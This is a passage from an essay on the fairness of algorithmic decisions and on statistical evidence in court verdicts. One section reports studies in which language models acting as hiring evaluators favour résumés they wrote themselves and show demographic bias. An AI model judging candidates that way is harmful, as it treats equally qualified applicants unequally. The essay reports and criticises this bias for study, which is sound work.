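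Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach hold that an arbitrary decision is always wrong to some extent, although other considerations can outweigh the wrong. Creel and Hellman take the opposite view in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), published in the same special issue of the *Canadian Journal of Philosophy*. They imagine a lender whose algorithm turns away good applicants because of a meaningless pattern in its data. The lender serves its own interests badly, they argue, but applicants have no general right that it pursue profit efficiently. Refusing someone because of their race does wrong them, but not because it is arbitrary.

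Creel and Hellman do not think the Like Cases Maxim gives rejected applicants a better complaint, because they hold that people are alike or different only in relation to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman may be equally good at making widgets but very unequal at basketball. Similarly, if the purpose of the mortgage system is to predict default, the mother and the second applicant are alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach agree that the maxim is incomplete until other principles specify which differences matter, but they take those principles from justice, not from the lender's aims. The two pairs therefore disagree about whether a lender may decide for itself what makes applicants alike, and the maxim cannot resolve that disagreement.

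Creel and Hellman worry about scale. If many lenders use the same software, or train different software on the same data, every lender may reject a person whom one system misjudges. Creel and Hellman recommend randomness as a remedy. Several models can be about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, so a lender could pick one at random for each decision to avoid rejecting the same people every time.

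Random selection would do little for the mother, because it helps people whom good models rate differently, and accurate models will mostly rate her the same way because her risk is real. Creel and Hellman could still object if every lender refused her, since they think that even a rational exclusion needs justification when it closes off an important part of someone's life. But that objection would apply equally to the second applicant, and only Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's account explains why her case differs from his.

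### Human and machine reviewers

Experiments can partly test whether people notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), reports the experiment closest to the mortgage example. The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose whom to hire or lend to. Some received advice from a system built for accuracy, which favoured men and Germans, and others from a system built to be fair. They found that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased, so human oversight did not prevent discrimination. In interviews, participants generally put their employer's interests before fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the system. The loan officer in Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach's example works for a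 company that wants to maximise profits, and so would be under the same pressure to put the employer first.

People may also pick up new biases from an algorithm. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs with the help of simulated language models. Without advice, participants chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. HR Dive reported that they followed severely biased advice about 90% of the time, and that bias fell by 13% among people who first took an implicit association test. Following biased advice this often is close to doxastic negligence as Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach define it, and the 13% drop suggests that a prompt to reflect helps only a little.

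Admissions officers at an American university were harder to sway. Lee and colleagues built two similarly accurate models that placed over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking. For each of 19,545 applications, they showed officers the score from one model, chosen at random. Applicants were not meaningfully more likely to be admitted when officers saw the more favourable score. The officers did not defer to the scores, but that does not mean they corrected them. Both models also learned from the university's past decisions, so the experiment could not test whether officers would correct an injustice that both had learned.

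The best evidence that people can improve on an algorithm comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases, in which teams of social workers decided which families to investigate and could see a risk score for a randomly chosen subset. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among the children whose cases came with a score. The teams did not simply follow the score, and their notes suggest that it led them to consider facts outside the model, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. With the score, they also investigated fewer Black children whose predicted risk was low, although Black children made up only 4% of the sample. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the algorithm would have alone, but they could not test this directly for legal and practical reasons.

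Letting people override an algorithm can also do harm. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, reports that some judges outperform the algorithm's recommendations. It also cites a study of sentencing in which race predicted departures from the algorithm's advice, with longer sentences for Black people. The social workers had information that the model lacked, colleagues to discuss it with and full authority to disagree. A duty of caution is more likely to work under those conditions than when it is given to a loan officer working alone.

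Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach claim that only human beings can deliberate in the way justice requires. In a footnote, they assume that this will remain true at least until trustworthy, value-aligned artificial general intelligence exists, which they considered a distant prospect. They argue partly that a predictive system cannot consider possibilities missing from its data, such as how a change in the mother's circumstances would affect her finances. That is true of a credit-scoring model, but current language models can consider such possibilities. They can read her application, ask about the gaps in her employment and suggest other terms for the loan.

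Whether they would treat her fairly is less certain. Xu (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that language models favour résumés they wrote. In simulations of hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the evaluator were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates with human-written résumés. This plainly violates the Like Cases Maxim. *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) found decent accuracy but significant demographic bias. In *You Are Rejected!* (2025), nine models acting as hiring managers never advised against a candidate.

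These studies tested models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. The bankers and recruiters were not reliable either. The claim that only humans *can* deliberate about such cases is therefore out of date, but the duty of caution applies to a language model's recommendation as much as to a credit score. There may be other reasons to give a person authority over the decision that don't depend on ability, such as having somebody to hold to account.

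### Where the injustice lies

*Supervising Automated Decisions* (2023) argues that human reviewers, who come at the end of a process other people designed, cannot make up for a tool that is unfit for its purpose. A reviewer who cannot see the reasons behind a score does not know how much weight to give it, so institutions should confirm that a tool bases its scores on the right factors before anyone uses it.

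In *Liberalism and Automated Injustice* (2024), Lee-Stronach offers a way to look for the fault. He thinks the phrase "automated injustice" lumps together wrongs that need different remedies. He adapts a scheme from David Marr, who explained human vision at several levels, from the problem the visual system solves down to its physical parts. Lee-Stronach finds six places where injustice can arise in an automated institution.

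| Place | Example |
|---|---|
| Content: the subject of the decision | An employer predicts applicants' sexual orientation, even if it never uses the prediction |
| Computation: the goal and its constraints | A welfare department tries to recover as much money as possible and ignores mistaken demands |
| Representation: the data | Facial recognition software that learned mostly from white men's faces performs poorly for Black women |
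| Algorithm: the procedure | Feedback between data and algorithm makes existing disadvantage worse |
| Artefact: the code and hardware | Infrared sensors in soap dispensers fail to detect darker skin |
| Presentation: the explanation | People receive a debt notice that does not explain the calculation |

The welfare case resembles Robodebt, an Australian scheme that compared people's average income with the limit for receiving benefits. Suppose the limit is $1,500 a month. Someone has no income for six months, claims benefits, and then earns $4,000 a month for the next six. Their average is $2,000, so the system demands repayment of money they were entitled to. Better arithmetic would fix this error, but Lee-Stronach locates the injustice in the department's goal. A department whose only goal is to catch every overpayment could achieve it by demanding repayment from everyone.

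Lee-Stronach calls an injustice intrinsic if it lies within the system and extrinsic if it depends on the system's relation to the society around it. He grants that the line is hard to draw, and critics may object that no injustice is intrinsic because every system operates in some social setting. He keeps the distinction because an intrinsic fault gives people some reason, though not a conclusive one, to expect trouble wherever an institution uses the system.

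He does not apply this scheme to the mortgage lender, but it helps clarify the earlier argument. The lender's data may be complete and its code free of errors. The fault lies partly in its goal, which ignores the reasons for an applicant's risk, and partly in society, since the same goal might be harmless if everyone had childcare. On this analysis, the people who set the lender's goal bear more responsibility than the loan officer.

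In the chapter, Lee-Stronach also questions whether institutions should treat judgements about people as problems of prediction at all. One example is findings of legal liability, where a court may need the best explanation of the evidence instead of the most accurate forecast.

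## Court verdicts that rest on statistics

Suppose that 100 people carry televisions out of a shop during a riot. The till shows that only one of them paid, so the other 99 are thieves. The police stop Joe, one of the 100, but nobody knows whether he paid. On this evidence, there is a 99% chance that he stole his television. Most philosophers who discuss cases like this think a court should not convict. According to the philosopher Lewis Ross (2021), many of them reject verdicts based on bare statistics even when the chance of a mistake is extremely low.

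That is puzzling if a standard of proof is a threshold of probability. A standard of proof is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a court may accept it. In civil cases the usual standard is "more probable than not", which suggests a threshold of 50%. Criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and legal probabilists, who think all such standards are probability thresholds, set that one higher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism*, theorists have used decision theory to model these standards since the late 1960s. For example, if convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting has the better expected value once the probability of guilt exceeds 10/11, or about 91%, and the probability in Joe's case is well above that.

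Günther (2025), in *Probability of Guilt*, compares statistical evidence with eyewitness testimony. In the example, a video shows 99 of 100 prisoners killing a guard, but nobody can tell which prisoner stood aside. Many people would not convict a prisoner picked at random, but they would convict if a reliable eyewitness had seen him take part, even if the testimony made his guilt only 99% probable too. One difference is that the statistic applies equally to every prisoner, so a court that convicts one because of it has the same reason to convict all 100, though it knows that one is innocent. But a court that convicted 100 unrelated defendants on testimony of this quality would also expect to convict one innocent person, so the number of mistakes does not explain why the testimony seems better.

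### Evidence and its causes

In *Just Probabilities* (2023), Lee-Stronach defends legal probabilism against the charge that it lets courts find people liable on statistics alone. He argues that standards of proof reduce to probability thresholds, but that working out the relevant probability takes more than statistics. His argument combines formal methods of causal inference, the kind used for the diagram in the mortgage example, with an idea from Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986).

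In Thomson's main example, a civil case, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and she cannot see its colour. Red Cab operated six of every ten taxis in town that night and Green Cab the rest, so the probability that a Red Cab taxi caused the accident is 60%. That appears to meet the civil standard, yet most people are uncomfortable with making Red Cab pay. In her criminal case, Tice fires 95 pellets at a man and Simonson, acting independently, fires five. A single pellet kills the man, and nobody can tell whose it was. Tice is guilty of attempted murder, but Thomson doubts that a 95% probability is enough to convict him of murder.

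She suggests that people want evidence with an appropriate causal connection to the alleged fact, which these cases lack. The connection can take several forms. If a witness says the taxi looked red, its being red would explain the testimony. If Red Cab had held a drunken party for its drivers that evening, the party would help explain the accident. If a visibly drunk driver crashed a red taxi a few streets away soon afterwards, his drunkenness would explain both crashes. Red Cab's share of the taxis has no such connection to the accident.

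Thomson accepts some statistical evidence. If an employer's workforce differs sharply in racial composition from the local population, an intention to discriminate could explain both the difference and the employer's refusal to hire a particular applicant. The figures are then causal evidence for the applicant's claim. She does not think causal evidence is always more reliable than other evidence, since eyewitnesses are often wrong.

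Thomson thinks it is valuable because it keeps a correct verdict from being a matter of luck. Someone who holds five of the 100 tickets in a lottery has a 95% chance of losing, but a friend who knows only this does not *know* that the ticket holder will lose. A friend who has seen the seller tear up the only stub that could win has something like a guarantee. Thomson sympathises with the view that a jury needs a guarantee too. On that view, a criminal jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that it had facts that guaranteed guilt, and a civil jury would have to think it more likely than not that it had facts that guaranteed liability.

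Put that way, the causal requirement can itself become a threshold of probability. The court would ask how likely it is that the defendant is guilty and that the evidence depends on that guilt, meaning that the evidence would not exist if the defendant were innocent:

P(guilty, and the evidence depends on guilt | the evidence) > threshold

This formula and the figures that follow are a simple illustration of how causes and probabilities can combine, not Lee-Stronach's own model. The probability that Joe is guilty is 99%, but the probability in the formula is 0, because the till would have shown one sale whether the paying customer was Joe or somebody else.

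Suppose there is no till record, and Joe is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent. A witness accuses 95% of the thieves she sees and 1% of the honest customers. Among 100 thieves and 100 honest customers, she would make 95 correct accusations and one false one, so the probability that Joe is guilty, given her accusation, is 95/96, or about 99%. If she would accuse one person in 100 whatever they did, she would have made one of her 95 correct accusations even without a theft. The other 94 depend on the theft, so the probability in the formula is 94/96, or about 98%. The two kinds of evidence make Joe's guilt equally probable, but only the testimony raises the probability in the formula above a threshold of, say, 95%.

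Adding an unreliable witness to the till record would not be enough to convict Joe. If a witness accuses 60% of thieves but also 50% of honest customers, her accusation raises the probability of Joe's guilt from 99% to 99.2%. The probability that he is guilty and that her accusation depends on his guilt is only about 17%. A court that used this test could consider the statistics, but could not convict on them just because a nearly worthless witness also accused him.

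### DNA matches

Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) point out in *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness* that courts do accept some statistics, including figures for how rare a genetic profile is. The hardest cases are those where the police have no suspect until a database search produces a match, and the match is the only evidence. If a court may convict on a match alone, it is hard to see at first why it may not convict Joe.

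A causal account gives a good explanation of how DNA evidence differs from the till record. The attacker's body left the sample, so the DNA profile depends on who the attacker was. If someone other than the defendant had left the sample, its profile would almost certainly not have matched the defendant's. Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025), in *Evidence Without Injustice*, likewise trace the value of DNA evidence to its causal connection with the crime. The DNA statistic measures how often a match would occur by coincidence, whereas the till record measures how common guilt is in a group Joe belongs to.

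Even with the causal connection, a match can be weak evidence. If one person in 10 million has the profile, and 60 million people besides the defendant could have left the sample, about six of them will match it too. Without other evidence, the probability that the defendant left it is then about one in seven, or 14%. If only one person in 10 billion has the profile, the probability rises to about 99.4%. Thomson reasons in the same way about a witness who sees a bald, very tall, left-handed, one-legged killer. If a hundred men in the world fit that description, the evidence against any one of them is weak, but if only one does, evidence that the killer fit it is evidence against him.

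For DNA, the probability that the defendant left the sample and the probability that the match depends on his having left it are nearly the same. This supports keeping a probability threshold alongside the causal test, since the 14% match has the right kind of cause but is far too weak to convict anyone. Even the 99.4% is only the probability that the defendant left the sample. The court still needs to know whether he committed the crime or had been there earlier for an innocent reason, and whether the laboratory made a mistake.

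### Rival accounts

Sarah Moss thinks a court may convict only if it knows that the defendant is guilty. As Günther explains her view, people forming beliefs about someone often have a moral duty to keep in mind that this person may be an exception to a generalisation. If a court keeps in mind that Joe may be the one who paid, it cannot rule that out, so it does not know that he is a thief.

Günther objects that if proof requires knowledge, then no court has ever proved an innocent person guilty, because nobody can know something false. This would be so even when the jury did everything right and a very convincing witness misled it. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann similarly objects that the causal account implausibly rules out wrongful convictions for which nobody is at fault. This objection succeeds if the law requires an actual causal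 connection between guilt and the evidence, but not if it requires only a high probability of one, because a jury can reasonably judge the connection probable and still be wrong. An account that combines Thomson's idea with probabilities can therefore avoid the objection.

Martin Smith's account resembles his proposal about the poisonous pills, which was to ignore outcomes that would need a special explanation. He holds that evidence normally supports a claim if, given that evidence, it would be less normal for the claim to be false than true, in the sense of needing more explanation. If a police officer saw John climb the fence at a rodeo, but John had paid, that would need an explanation, which might be that he bought a ticket and then climbed the fence for fun. If the only evidence is that 700 of the 1,000 spectators did not pay, John could be one of the 300 who did without any special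 explanation, and the same is true in Joe's case.

Blome-Tillmann replies that statistics sometimes do provide normic support, an objection Silva discusses in *Legal Standards of Proof*. In the example, Luis, a 22-year-old political science student, attends a bullfight where 700 of 1,000 spectators got in without paying, and activists claim responsibility. About 86% of people his age disapprove of bullfighting, as do 83% of people with his academic background. If Luis paid, one wants to know why he was there, yet it would still be wrong to find him liable on these figures. Silva answers that a fact can be harder to explain without needing more explanation, but he thinks a revised version of the example succeeds. He tries to save Smith's account by appealing to evidence of a person's own goal-directed dispositions, which would exclude a case based on Luis's age and degree.

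DNA evidence is a further problem for Smith. If two unrelated people share a profile, that is a coincidence, and it seems to need no more explanation than a lottery win. His account therefore has trouble explaining why a court may rely on a DNA match but not on the till record. A causal account can explain the difference by reference to the sample.

Günther himself proposes that a court should convict only if it rationally believes the defendant is guilty, which requires the probability of guilt to stay high whatever the court thinks it might learn. If the court learned that the person who paid was either Joe or the woman behind him, the probability of Joe's guilt would fall from 99% to 50%. But if the court considers only two possibilities, that Joe stole the television and that he paid for it, nothing it could learn would lower the probability without settling whether he is guilty. Günther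 uses a longer list, with one possibility for each of the 100 people who might have paid, because the statistic makes them all equally serious candidates. His answer still depends on how one divides up the possibilities, as Lee-Stronach's did in the case of the pills.

Others doubt that bare statistics lack some special property that other evidence has. Steele and Colyvan (2023), in *Meta-uncertainty and the proof paradoxes*, place them at the extreme end of a continuum of cases that are open to challenge because the underlying model is uncertain. On this account, the 99% figure is a problem because one can question whether the group of 100 is the right basis for judging Joe. This is plausible for real statistics, but less so for the invented cases, where the figures are stipulated to be beyond dispute and people are still reluctant to convict.

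### Objections to a causal standard

Di Bello and colleagues cite *Just Probabilities* when they describe "diagnostic" evidence, which the crime causes, such as a fingerprint. They contrast it with "predictive" evidence, such as a violent childhood, which may help to cause a crime. They argue that a court restricted to diagnostic evidence would lose too much, because predictive evidence often helps to explain what happened and why. This objection does not defeat a causal standard like the one illustrated above, under which evidence of a motive can raise the initial probability of guilt but a conviction still requires evidence that the crime caused.

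Thomson's broader version is more exposed, because she also counts causes of the alleged fact, such as the drunken party. A violent childhood may be a cause of crime in the same way, so her test would let in the kind of profiling that makes many people uneasy. Di Bello and colleagues propose to exclude it on grounds of fairness. They require that, among innocent defendants, changing a person's race, class or gender should make no difference to the risk of conviction:

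P(convict | do(group A), do(innocent)) = P(convict | do(group B), do(innocent))

The "do" means setting the value in a causal model instead of observing it. Relying on a violent childhood breaks this rule if poverty makes such childhoods more common. Matching a shoe size to a footprint complies with it, since the size incriminates someone only because of what investigators found at the scene. The rule is a useful addition, but it does not explain the television case, where race, class and gender are irrelevant.

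That case also reveals a gap in the causal test. If Joe is a thief, his theft is one of the 99 that left the till showing only one sale. Had he paid and everyone else acted as they did, the till would have shown two, so in that sense the record does depend on his guilt. The test excludes the record only if one imagines Joe changing places with the customer who paid, so that the number of sales stays at one. Thomson gives a reason to imagine it that way, because she requires the evidence to be causally connected to a feature that distinguishes the defendant from the other candidates. But this is a further principle about which alternatives matter, and a causal model does not supply it. The difficulty does not arise in her own cases, because Red Cab's share of the taxis would have been the same whichever taxi had caused the accident.

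The most serious objection comes from defenders of statistical evidence. Günther reports that Ross, in *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* (2021), argues that legal practice already allows some convictions on purely statistical evidence. In work on civil cases, Ross argues that courts should sometimes find defendants liable on that basis, because refusing to do so can wrong the injured party. Under the causal test, no number of independent statistics would be enough for a verdict, but Ross points out that the more of them incriminate the same person, the harder it is to believe that a verdict against that person would be wrong.

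Refusing to use statistics also leads to more mistakes. Red Cab will on average have caused six in ten accidents like Mrs Smith's, so a court that always makes it pay is wrong four times in ten, and one that never does is wrong six times. In the television case, convicting all 100 people punishes one innocent person, while acquitting them all frees 99 thieves. If a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, convicting everyone is much better. So a probabilist who sets the threshold by weighing the two kinds of mistake needs a separate reason to apply it to anything other than the plain probability of guilt.

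Thomson argues that it is unjust to penalize someone when only luck would make the verdict true. This argument is persuasive when the penalty is prison, and it may justify letting many thieves go. It is weaker when a court must decide which of two companies should pay for an accident, because refusing to hold Red Cab liable leaves the whole cost with Mrs Smith, who was not at fault.
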